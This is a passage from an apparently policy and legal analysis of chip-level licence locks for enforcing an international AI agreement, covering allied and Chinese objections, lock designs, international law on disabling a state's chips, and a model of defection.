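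The order concerned models, which run on the company's own servers and are much easier to withdraw than chips in a customer's building. Still, it is the closest thing to a real test of how allies react. Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock* reports that European companies and public authorities were already using the models, and that a hospital or local council can't easily replace an advanced model overnight. Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, said the country had "rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves". The European Commission's spokesperson said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

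The Decoder quotes researchers who disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete at that level and should instead secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the fears overblown. He describes the order as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) and says the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. He argues that if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without shutting down its most profitable companies. This is a reasonable reading of motives, but it would not much reassure a hospital administrator, since the models were switched off whatever the motive.

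Reiners also reports that the EU asked for guarantees of future access to American chips and models. Its senior digital official, Roberto Viola, made this his first request when he went to Washington to sign the EU into Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, but he returned without any guarantees.

European governments have begun funding alternatives. In April 2026 the Commission awarded contracts worth up to €180 million to four European cloud providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europe Doesn't Need to Decouple From US Tech*. Even the full amount, about $197 million, would buy only roughly 6,600 H100s at $30,000 each. Businesses seem less worried than ministers. Analysts quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* say that most European firms still put performance ahead of sovereignty, and the EU depends on outside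 suppliers for over 80 per cent of its key digital products and services. Customers can keep buying for years from a supplier they resent depending on, as with the F-35.

### Licences granted in Washington

A supplier that can cut off computing power can threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Chinese scholars have made this argument in the most detail. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes an American move towards "a global licensing system centered on Washington". Under such a system, a country might need White House approval to train its own frontier model.

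Their main exhibit is a draft rule that leaked in early March 2026. As Fudan University describes it, the rule would have sorted buyers by the number of Nvidia GB300 chips they wanted:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could get an exemption, subject to checks on who they were.
- Larger buyers would need prior approval and would have to disclose their customers and the purpose of the data centre. American officials might also claim the right to inspect the servers and logs.
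- For projects above 200,000 chips, the host government would have to give security assurances, and the buyer would have to invest in American AI.

The scholars say that data centres on these terms would sit on a country's own soil but increasingly function as an American "enclave". They acknowledge that the administration withdrew the rule that month without issuing it. A White House official had said the draft did not reflect the president's position. The suspicion extends beyond China. Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden, said the draft's global reach raised concerns that Washington wanted leverage over its allies.

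A column in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Afera Jensen Huang je le vrh ledene gore*, argues that the United States would gain leverage by letting Chinese developers use computing power from providers who could switch it off in an emergency.

By the end of 2026 the United States had done part of what the Fudan scholars described without locks in the chips, using only its authority over the companies that own them. Since 19 November the Commerce Department has required foreign data centres to hold a licence if they provide Chinese companies with computing power above a certain threshold, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. It also requires licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The newspaper cites an estimate that rented foreign data centres supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power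 and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 per cent. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia.

Importing states bear the burden of such controls. Ansari writes that hardware enforcement concentrates power over critical infrastructure in a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, and that importing states will resist it. He cites earlier work on countries' worries about "AI protectionism". He also cites work on the "Compute South" and "Compute Desert", countries that have little or no advanced computing and hardly any say in how others govern it.

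### Moves towards Chinese chips

A state that distrusts foreign chips can buy domestic ones. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, analysts already doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it, according to TRT World. A year later Beijing was still reportedly reluctant, as its own chip industry gained momentum (The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026)). Huawei now says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. According to Eastland, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026 and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

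This had causes besides the H20 dispute. Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2025, and the American conditions on H200 sales made shipments hard to approve in any case. Chinese AI companies have also kept using smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, so the government seems to worry more about backdoors than the engineers do. The companies have practical reasons to use Nvidia chips, since Chinese alternatives need more power and cost more to use, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

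The direction still matters for an AI agreement, because every chip a state makes without a lock shortens its breakout time. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country. Announcing that all future American chips would carry a lock the buyer's country doesn't control could plausibly have the same effect, years before any locks were in place.

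### A supplier's control and a treaty's control

None of the Chinese or European complaints above is about a lock that the complaining government would help design and control. No major government appears to have said publicly whether it would accept one. So there is strong evidence that states dislike a supplier's unilateral control, but little evidence of how they would treat control agreed by treaty.

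A treaty should weaken some of these objections. A lock that every party knows about is not a hidden backdoor, and the burden is less one-sided if the lock applies to American chips in American data centres. Monitoring could also reveal less. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, expect governments to reject chips that "call home" with details of their work, and propose that the chip check compliance locally. Ansari thinks this can only partly resolve the objection, because perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict.

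Other objections would remain however many governments controlled the signature. A hospital would lose its AI model whether one government or five withheld the signature, and a thief could use stolen keys regardless of who had agreed to them.

Under the treaty that people usually cite as a precedent, states let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear sites, but Ansari points out that the agency works by consent and has no power to disable a reactor remotely. He also says the 2024 FlexHEG proposal conceded that fully automatic compliance checks on the chip were unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

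An exit lock is especially hard to defend on the grounds that the state consented to it. The state consents when it joins, but the lock only matters once the state has changed its mind, perhaps under a different government. Voters who elected that government to leave the agreement would find that an earlier government had given other countries the power to switch off their country's chips.

### Designs that rivals could trust

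*Open and jointly reviewed designs* address the fear of hidden access and, to some extent, the fear of flaws. Aarne and Petrie think commercial security chips would often fall short, because companies build them for lower stakes and rush them to market. They consider open projects such as OpenTitan, a published design for a security chip, a better starting point. Publication may not be enough for a suspicious state, since people have long speculated that the NSA hid subtle weaknesses in two public American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that experts from rival states make the designers justify every choice, or that the states design the device together from scratch.

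Publishing the lock's design barely reduces the cost of leaving the agreement, because the lock still needs a signature from abroad. The drawback is that a departing state's engineers will know the design thoroughly. This matters little for the cryptography, because a good scheme stays secure when everyone knows how it works. It matters more for the enclosure, because a published drawing shows an attacker what lies behind each wall.

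*Redundant components from rival blocs* suit states that will not trust a joint design. Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, all traffic passes through both, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. Neither bloc can then secretly free its own chips through a backdoor in its own processor, because the two outputs would no longer match. Countries outside the blocs can trust the pair as long as they believe the blocs aren't colluding. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the security overhead rises from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, which adds $150 million for a data centre with $3 billion of chips.

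Redundancy keeps the full exit cost and may raise it, since the departing state has to defeat both processors or the mechanism that compares them. But it protects better against secret release than against secret shutdown. If one bloc hid a trigger that made its processor give wrong answers, the outputs would stop matching and the other bloc's chips would lock down. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the comparison to later work, and preventing this kind of shutdown seems to be one of the harder problems.

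### Keeping the hospitals running

*A guaranteed minimum of computing* directly addresses the objection about essential services. Some of a state's chips would keep running whatever the other parties did. How much this would shorten the delay for a state that leaves the agreement depends on how many chips are guaranteed and whether they can be used for any kind of work.

In the earlier example, a state has a million locked H100-equivalents, 50,000 hidden ones, and factories making 200,000 unlocked ones a year. It wants to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the locks hold. The table shows what happens if the guaranteed chips can be used for anything, including the run.

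| Share of locked chips guaranteed | Chips that keep running | Days to finish the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 156 |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | 145 |
| 5 per cent | 50,000 | 111 |
| 10 per cent | 100,000 | 84 |
| 25 per cent | 250,000 | 46 |
| 50 per cent | 500,000 | 26 |

A guarantee of 1 per cent shortens the delay only slightly here, while one of 10 per cent shortens it by nearly half. Under a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP, even 1 per cent is too much, because 10,000 chips would reach it in under three days. There seems to be no published estimate of how many chips a country's hospitals, banks and emergency services need, so it is hard to say how large a guarantee a government would insist on. The armed forces would presumably want guaranteed chips too.

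The delay shrinks much less if a ruleset limits the guaranteed chips to small, isolated clusters or approved models, as the baseline in the FlexHEG reports does. In that case, the guaranteed minimum mainly reduces the state's loss of ordinary services.

*Exempting civilian inference* goes further. Inference means running an existing model, which is how hospitals and banks mostly use AI. Under this exemption, the chips would keep running existing models after the state left and would be blocked only from training new ones. Breakout time for a large training run would stay the same, provided the device could distinguish the two kinds of work. The exit cost would fall a long way, because a government that wanted only to keep its AI services would lose very little by leaving.

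Training and inference are getting harder to tell apart. Ansari warns that the boundary may stop being reliable, because a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and keeping the best. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with some further training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP, that is under 10^24, so a device set to catch only large runs would not detect it.

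Limiting an exemption to civilian use raises a separate difficulty, because a chip can check which model it is running but not who will use the answers. The other parties would have to take the state's word that an exempt data centre was not working for its army.

### Who signs

Licences issued by the state's own government would satisfy nearly everyone who objects to foreign control, because no other country could stop the chips or threaten to. They would still help against smugglers. On their own, they would not make leaving any harder, because the departing government would go on signing them. The binding commitments described earlier would restore some of the delay, since the state could not cancel its current commitment.

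*Shared keys* address the objection to relying on a single supplier. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would require a quorum of authorised parties, perhaps representatives on an international body, to approve changes to the rules. If renewals work the same way, and the remaining parties have enough keys to renew without the departing state, its chips can still be locked when it leaves. A member would then fear a hostile coalition instead of a hostile supplier, which is an improvement if the coalition is hard to assemble. A country without a key gains little, since a group of governments can now cut it off instead of one. Two rivals still can't use the method on each other without a third party.

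Each remedy that reassures a state about the declared switch also weakens the lock, because a state that can always keep its own chips running can keep them running after it leaves the agreement. Open designs and redundant processors leave the lock intact because they address undeclared switches. The parties can choose how much computing the lock covers, but no signing rule or design removes the conflict.

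### Fear of AI itself

Defenders of these schemes reply that governments accept intrusive limits when they fear the alternative more. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that as the risks of AI become more obvious, the main obstacle to a deal could be that neither side trusts the other to keep it. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the United States would pause if the dangers became intolerable and said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A government in that position can get a lock on its rival's chips by accepting one on its own. Ammann helped write the FlexHEG reports, so she is defending her own proposal, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

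They also suggest giving states subsidised access to the best models in return for giving up frontier development. A state that left the agreement would lose this access, so it would have more reason to stay. But the offer depends on a promise of the kind the EU asked Washington for and did not get, and after June 2026 European governments would want to know who could withdraw the access.

The nuclear record partly supports this reply, because states do admit inspectors to sensitive sites. But nuclear inspectors have never had an off-switch, so the record doesn't show that fear would persuade states to accept a foreign one. A commenter on Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's article asked, "If you were Xi, would you accept this solution?" The answer would depend largely on whether China held keys and whether the lock restricted American data centres equally. At present Nvidia's firmware-signing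 key is under American jurisdiction, so a Chinese leader would have good reason to say no.

Governments would also have to become afraid of AI early enough, because the CNAS team estimates that locked chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. If governments wait until they are frightened, most of the chips they own will have no lock. If they begin now, they have to accept the hardware while they are still more worried about each other than about AI. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse ask only for investment in the technology at this stage, so that governments have the option later. Chips could carry a dormant lock that the parties activate by agreement, but after the H20 affair, Beijing would probably call such a lock in an American chip a backdoor.

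## Whether international law permits disabling another state's chips

No court appears to have ruled on whether one government may stop another state's chips from working. The answer depends on whether the agreement still binds that state and on how the others stop its chips. Four cases cover most of the possibilities:

- A licence lapses during the notice period, as the agreement provides.
- After a lawful withdrawal, the remaining parties do not renew a licence.
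- After a lawful withdrawal, they send a command that disables the chips.
- They disable the chips because the state has broken the agreement.

Two bodies of law apply. The law of treaties, whose main text is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), determines which states an agreement still binds. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The law of state responsibility determines what follows when a state breaks an obligation. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

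Under those Articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation that binds it at the time. So the remaining parties need a legal excuse for disabling another state's chips only if they owe that state a duty not to disable them.

### Duties that remain after exit

When a state leaves an AI agreement, the other parties still owe it the duties that all states owe each other. Three of these duties are relevant to disabling its chips.

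The rule of *non-intervention* has the clearest test. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice defined unlawful intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The court found that the United States had met this test by arming Nicaraguan rebels, but not by ending aid to Nicaragua, cutting its sugar quota by 90 per cent or imposing a trade embargo.

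*The ban on force* comes from the UN Charter, and lawyers disagree about how it applies to cyber operations. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an unofficial study by 19 legal experts, compares a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of a conventional attack to determine whether it counts as force. Some of the experts thought the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached the higher threshold of an armed attack. Operations that cause no physical damage are harder to classify. In 2019 France and the Netherlands did not rule out treating one as force, and in 2021 Norway gave digital sabotage of a country's banking system as a possible example.

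*Sovereignty* is a state's authority over its own territory. Most governments that have published a position think a cyber operation can violate it without coercion or force. Britain has disagreed since 2018, because it sees sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, not a rule that a state can break. The Tallinn experts agreed that an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a loss of function that forces the owner to repair or replace physical parts, but they could not agree about smaller effects. Germany said in 2021 that impairing a system's function can violate sovereignty if the effect is more than negligible.

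A locked chip does not fit easily into these categories. It is physically intact, and a valid signature would restart it within seconds. But if no signature comes, the owner has to defeat the lock or buy another chip, which looks much more like the loss of function the Tallinn experts had in mind. A short interruption is therefore easier to defend legally than a permanent one.

### A licence that lapses during the notice period

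Suppose the agreement requires 12 months' notice and provides that licences for a departing state's chips will expire before the withdrawal takes effect. The state is still a party during the notice period, and it accepted this term when it joined. Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a party to withdraw in conformity with the treaty's own provisions, so the exit terms are part of the right to leave. The remaining parties can lawfully let the licences lapse because they are carrying out the agreement, and it is hard to make a serious argument otherwise.

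The answer changes if the agreement is silent. A state that has given notice keeps all its rights as a member until the withdrawal takes effect. If the approvers have promised to renew the licences of every member that follows the rules, they would break that promise by refusing to renew a state's licences because it has given notice. The departing state could then complain of a breach itself, and might have grounds for countermeasures.

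Under Article 68 of the Convention, a state may also revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Other governments never agreed on whether a state could suspend a notice period and later resume it. An AI agreement with licences would need to settle this, and a state that revoked its notice should get its licences back. The other parties could not return that state to full membership if they had already destroyed its chips.

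If an agreement has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave under Article 56 only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. A state that walks out without meeting these conditions is still bound, and its conduct belongs with the breaches discussed below.

### A licence that nobody renews after withdrawal

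Under Article 70, a lawful withdrawal releases both sides from further duty to perform the treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The departing state no longer has to limit its training, and the others no longer have to sign its licences. General international law contains no separate duty to keep another country's computers running. The court in *Nicaragua* said that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful conduct retorsion, and a state can engage in it without first showing that the other side did anything wrong.

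The departing state could reply that refusing a signature is another way of switching off its chips. The International Law Commission's commentary gives this reply some support. The Commission writes that states have faced claims over omissions at least as often as over positive acts, and that there is no difference in principle between the two. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

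But an omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act. Albania had a duty to warn ships, whereas the duty to sign licences ended when the withdrawal took effect. Sending a disabling command is legally riskier than refusing to sign, because states already have general duties not to interfere with equipment on each other's territory. The remaining parties would need to show why those duties did not apply.

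The harder objection is that the chip needs a signature only because somebody designed it that way, so installing the lock and later withholding the signature are one operation. The Commission accepts that an action and an omission can together make a state responsible, and gives the example of a neutral country that lays mines off its own coast and fails to give the required notice.

Whether the comparison works depends on how the lock got into the chip. If the departing state knowingly agreed to the lock, installing it was lawful and the later refusal breaches no duty. If the lock was secret, like the off-switch that China suspected in the H20, the state never consented, and the refusal completes an act that was arguably unlawful from the start. The legal difference between refusing and commanding therefore seems to hold when the state knew about and accepted the dependence. Lawyers who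 look mainly at effects would give that difference less weight, since either method leaves the government with data centres that do not work.

The purpose of a refusal could also matter. If the remaining parties simply decline to support a rival's training programme, their refusal resembles the cut to the sugar quota. They would come closer to coercion if they offered to restart the chips only when the state changed its foreign policy, which it may decide freely. Scholars have long disagreed about when economic pressure becomes unlawful intervention, and the court in *Nicaragua* set a high threshold without defining it exactly.

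The departing state might also claim that it had already acquired a right to working chips. Article 70 of the Convention preserves any right or legal situation that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. This is a good argument for letting licences already issued run until they expire. It does not obviously entitle the state to new licences, because the chips it acquired under the agreement were chips that require them. The Convention's drafters also explained that the article concerns the rights of states and not the vested interests of private owners, so a cloud company would need another legal basis for a claim.

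Refusing to renew after a lawful withdrawal is therefore probably lawful under general international law. Other treaties could still forbid it.

### Trade and investment treaties

In *Nicaragua*, the court found that the American embargo on Nicaragua was not unlawful intervention but did breach a friendship and commerce treaty that the two countries had signed in 1956.

For most states today, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are the obvious candidate for a law against disabling another state's chips. Nobody has tested whether withholding a licence for a chip already sold counts as a restriction on trade in goods or services. If it does, the states still in the AI agreement would probably rely on the security exceptions, such as Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Article XXI lets a WTO member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests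 in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

WTO panels have held that a government cannot simply declare such an emergency. Li and Kasap (2025) summarise the main rulings in *National security and intellectual property protection of critical technologies*. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's defence of its restrictions on Ukrainian goods passing through its territory, because relations between the two countries amounted to such an emergency. In 2022 a panel rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. In a dispute over labels on goods from Hong Kong, another panel described an emergency as a total or near-total collapse of relations, though not necessarily a military one.

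A state's departure from an AI agreement might create an emergency of this kind if the state immediately began training a model that others considered an extinction risk, but probably not if it left because inspections were too expensive and kept running the same customer services. The exception also covers goods meant for military supply, which could include locked chips that served the armed forces. The United States maintains that each government judges its own security interests and that panels have no authority to review that judgment. A government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to function since 2019.

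Disabling chips that a departing state's companies own abroad could breach investment treaties. Suppose China left the agreement and Britain stopped signing licences for a Chinese-owned data centre in Britain. The China–UK investment agreement requires fair and equitable treatment of Chinese investments and has no security exception, as Li and Kasap point out, although British security law limits Britain's commitments under it. The data centre's owner might have a claim even if the Chinese government did not. Locking only the chips on Chinese territory would largely avoid such claims.

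### A disabling command after lawful withdrawal

A command to disable another state's chips needs a legal justification, and that state's withdrawal from the agreement cannot provide one. *Countermeasures* are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state end or repair a wrong. Article 49 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows them only against a state that has committed a wrongful act. A state that withdraws on the treaty's own terms is exercising a right. If it then trains a large model, it does not break the agreement, because the agreement's ban no longer binds it.

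The remaining parties could rely on a breach of a legal duty outside the agreement. States have a customary duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries, a duty that developed mainly from cases about pollution. A government that trains a very dangerous model might breach it. This argument is plausible but untested, and it would require evidence of a serious risk from that particular project, since a general belief that large models are dangerous would probably not be enough.

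Under Article 25, a state may invoke *necessity* even if the other state has done nothing wrong, but only if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and the state that invokes necessity may still owe compensation. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone would say that it is such a peril. A court would ask whether the peril was imminent when the command to disable the chips was sent, and whether sanctions or negotiation could have worked. The condition about the other state's interests would be hard to meet if the command also stopped hospitals and banks.

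Self-defence seems an even weaker justification. The UN Charter recognises it in response to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* relies on self-defence anyway, arguing that threats from superintelligence are so large and fast that states may have to act first. Most governments reject force against a threat that is not yet imminent. The treaty's drafters also admit that they are not well versed in international law.

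Without one of these excuses, whether the command is lawful depends on what it does. A command that burns out the chips, for example by closing their antifuses, causes physical damage in another country. Nearly every government that recognises a rule of sovereignty would consider that a violation, and if the command destroyed thousands of chips, many would call it a use of force.

States disagree about how international law treats a command that pauses the chips without damaging them. France and Germany would probably consider it a violation of sovereignty. Britain would ask whether it was coercive, but in 2022 its attorney general described coercion broadly, as depriving a state of control over matters it may decide freely. A command meant to stop a state from training its own models seems to fit that description. So even a reversible command is probably unlawful after a state lawfully withdraws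 from the agreement, unless its earlier consent still covers the command.

### Chips disabled because of a breach

A breach gives the remaining parties two separate options. They can suspend their own duties under the treaty, or they can take countermeasures.

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* covers suspension after a *material breach*, which is either a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit. A secret training run far above the ceiling would almost certainly qualify, and so would leaving without notice. A state therefore cannot make its withdrawal lawful just by announcing that it has left.

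After a material breach, the other parties can unanimously suspend the treaty towards the state responsible, including any duty to renew that state's licences. If they can't all agree, a party can suspend its own obligations when the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, because each member limits itself only if the others do. An agreement that caps AI training would be similar.

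The Convention's procedure is slow, though. A party that wants to suspend the treaty must notify the others and normally wait at least three months for objections, except in "cases of special urgency", but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. The remaining parties would surely claim urgency, but writing a faster procedure into the agreement would be safer, and Article 60 allows it.

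Countermeasures can begin sooner and can cover conduct that suspension does not excuse, such as sending a command. They are subject to conditions in Articles 49 to 54:

- They must aim to make the state comply, and must end once it does.
- They should be reversible as far as possible.
- They may not involve the threat or use of force, or breach duties that protect fundamental human rights.
- They must be in proportion to the injury.
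- The state taking them must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

Withholding a licence meets these conditions unusually well, because it is closely connected to the rule the state broke and signing the licence reverses it. A command that pauses the chips could also meet them. Burning out antifuses would be very hard to justify, since nobody can undo it when the state returns to compliance.

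Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. If every party's position depends on every other party's restraint, a breach by one probably counts as an injury to all the others. Scholars and governments disagree about whether other states may take countermeasures too. The International Law Commission could not settle the question in Article 54 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. In 2019, Estonia argued that states may take countermeasures to support an injured ally in cyberspace, while France rejected the idea. If a country that held a key but was not a party to the agreement helped to send a command, the legality of its action would therefore be disputed.

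A breach just before exit is more complicated. At a 2010 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many states affirmed that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. But once the withdrawal takes effect, the training ban no longer binds the state, so other states can use countermeasures only to obtain reparation for the earlier breach, not to enforce the ban. Suppose the agreement required the state to hand over its large clusters during the notice period, as MIRI's does, and the state kept them. The others could argue that it must surrender the clusters now as reparation, and that they may keep the chips locked until it does. This is probably the strongest case for acting against a state that is no longer a member.

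### When a company holds the key

If Nvidia decided on its own to stop signing licences, the customer might sue for breach of contract, but the United States would not normally be responsible. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a private company's conduct counts as the state's only in certain cases, such as when the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The court in *Nicaragua* interpreted control narrowly. It held that although the rebels depended heavily on American money and support, the United States would be responsible for their conduct only if it had effective control over the specific operations.

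A government can't avoid responsibility by ordering a company to act for it, because the order is itself an act of the state. The uncertain cases involve informal pressure. An official might tell a manufacturer that continuing to sign would be unwise, or the manufacturer might guess what its government wanted. The departing state would then struggle to prove that the government had given an instruction. If the government later acknowledged and adopted the company's decision as its own, it would become responsible under Article 11.

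Sharing the keys among several approvers does not reduce each one's responsibility. If two governments sign an unlawful disabling command, the injured state can hold each of them responsible. If an international agency sends the command, separate rules on international organisations apply, and its member states may still be responsible for their own part in it.

### Hospitals and other civilian services

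A lock is probably hardest to justify as proportionate when it affects a whole country. Suppose a state uses 100,000 of its million chips for a forbidden training run, while the other 900,000 run hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses. If the approvers locked all million, the response would look excessive. It would look more proportionate if nobody could tell which chips the state was using, or if the state could easily move the run to different ones. A lock that blocks training but leaves existing models running would avoid most of the problem.

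These limits, including the proportionality rule, apply to countermeasures, and a refusal to renew after a lawful withdrawal is not one. Human-rights treaties might apply to the refusal, but governments disagree about whether they owe duties to people in another country whom they do not control. The UN committee that oversees economic and social rights said in 1997 that states imposing sanctions must take those rights into account for the people affected. Its view carries some weight but does not bind governments.

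Oddly, if the remaining parties use countermeasures against a state that cheated, the law protects that state's patients more explicitly than it protects patients in a state that left properly. The agreement could correct this by guaranteeing some civilian computing in both cases.

### Whether consent survives exit

Consent is the simplest justification for a command that disables another state's chips. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an act is not wrongful towards a state that validly consented to it, provided the act stays within the limits of the consent. A state can consent in advance and for a limited time. If it lets foreign troops stay for five years, for example, their presence becomes unlawful in the sixth. A state leaving an AI agreement would similarly argue that it accepted the lock only while it was a member.

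That argument would probably succeed if the agreement did not mention the period after exit. But Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* releases a departing state "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so the parties can agree that particular obligations will continue.

States have accepted obligations that outlast an agreement before. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves, and investors went on bringing claims against Italy after its withdrawal in 2016. American law on nuclear exports is a closer precedent. Cooperation agreements must normally require the buyer to keep safeguards on the supplied material and equipment for as long as it holds them, even if the agreement ends. They must also let the United States demand the material and equipment back in certain circumstances, such as a nuclear test. An AI agreement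 could similarly attach conditions to the chips instead of to the state's membership.

Consent, however it is written, cannot excuse a violation of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states cannot set aside even by agreement. The standard example is the ban on aggression. Scholars disagree about whether a state can consent to force in advance. Some think it can do so by treaty, and point to the African Union's founding act, which lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. Others think the government in power must still consent when the force is used.

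*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* relies on very broad consent. Its Protective Actions, which still apply to a state that has left, include cyber sabotage, physically disabling facilities, and military strikes, and the parties agree not to treat them as aggression. That consent could plausibly support a non-destructive command to disable a former member's chips, but it is a much weaker basis for a strike. The draft extends the same actions to states that never joined, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that did not accept it.

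Threatening states that stay out of the agreement could undermine the consent of those that join. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state was forced into it by an unlawful threat or use of force. A country that signed because it feared a strike on its data centres could later argue that it never validly accepted the locks.

### Wording that would support revocation

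The safest wording would make the lock stop by default and give nobody a duty to restart it. For example:

> A licence gives no right to a further licence. Once a withdrawal takes effect, no Party is required to issue or renew a licence for any chip in the withdrawing State's territory. That State accepts that its chips will then stop working, and this Article continues to bind it for as long as it holds them.

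The first two sentences protect a refusal to sign. The last one uses the exception in Article 70 so that the state's acceptance continues after it leaves, which would also make it harder to claim that the refusal was unlawful intervention. After exit, the state's engineers would be free to try to break the locks unless the parties expressly added a duty not to.

Several other provisions would close gaps described above:

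- The agreement should state how the parties establish a breach, how many must agree to withhold licences, and how quickly they may act. These terms would replace the slower general procedure.
- If the parties want a disabling command, they should limit it to a reversible pause and say that consent to it survives withdrawal.
- They should restore the licences of a state that revokes its notice or returns to compliance.
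- They should agree not to bring trade claims against each other over licences. It is less certain that they can waive the claims of private investors.
- They should record that they expect countries to become heavily dependent on AI. Under Article 62, a state can sometimes escape a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but generally not one that the parties foresaw.

The agreement should also specify who decides a dispute and what happens to the chips in the meantime. Neither China nor the United States accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so without a clause granting jurisdiction, there might be no court to hear the case. Delay would favour the departing state if its chips kept running until a judgment, and the remaining parties if the chips stayed locked. Arbitrators could reduce the harm from a lock by ordering temporary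 licences for essential services while they considered the rest of the case.

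## Whether the threat of shutdown deters withdrawal or provokes escalation

A government deciding whether to leave an AI agreement will probably care more about what it could gain and how the others would respond than about the law. If its chips would stop working before it could train a better model, it may decide to stay. But the threat of shutdown may instead lead it to prepare in secret, leave earlier than it otherwise would, or retaliate when its data centres stop working.

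No government has yet faced this choice, so the evidence is indirect. It includes a simple mathematical model, theories about why states go to war, and the record of economic sanctions.

### A model of the decision to defect

Aarne and Petrie model two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. Either can defect, which in the model means secretly breaking the rules to get ahead. Once the other side finds out, it drops the limits too and the two race. The model has four quantities:

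- *U(C)* is the value to a state of continued cooperation, set at 1.
- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, measured against cooperation. If it is 2, the state values winning twice as much as the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or AI systems that nobody can control.
- *P(W|D)* is the probability that a state wins, given that it defected first and no catastrophe occurred.

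Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. The expected value of defecting first is therefore

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)*,

and the agreement holds while this is less than 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, *U(W)* is 1.5 and *P(doom)* is 10 per cent, so the agreement would hold if the first defector had up to about a 74 per cent chance of winning. Their appendix gives this limit correctly. Their main text suggests a limit of 75 per cent, but 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 is 1.01, just above the threshold of 1.

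A larger slip concerns states that fear catastrophe so much that they would cooperate even if defecting guaranteed victory. Aarne and Petrie say this happens when *P(doom)* exceeds 1 ÷ *U(W)*. Setting *P(W|D)* to 1 in their own inequality gives a different condition:

*P(doom)* > 1 − 1 ÷ *U(W)*.

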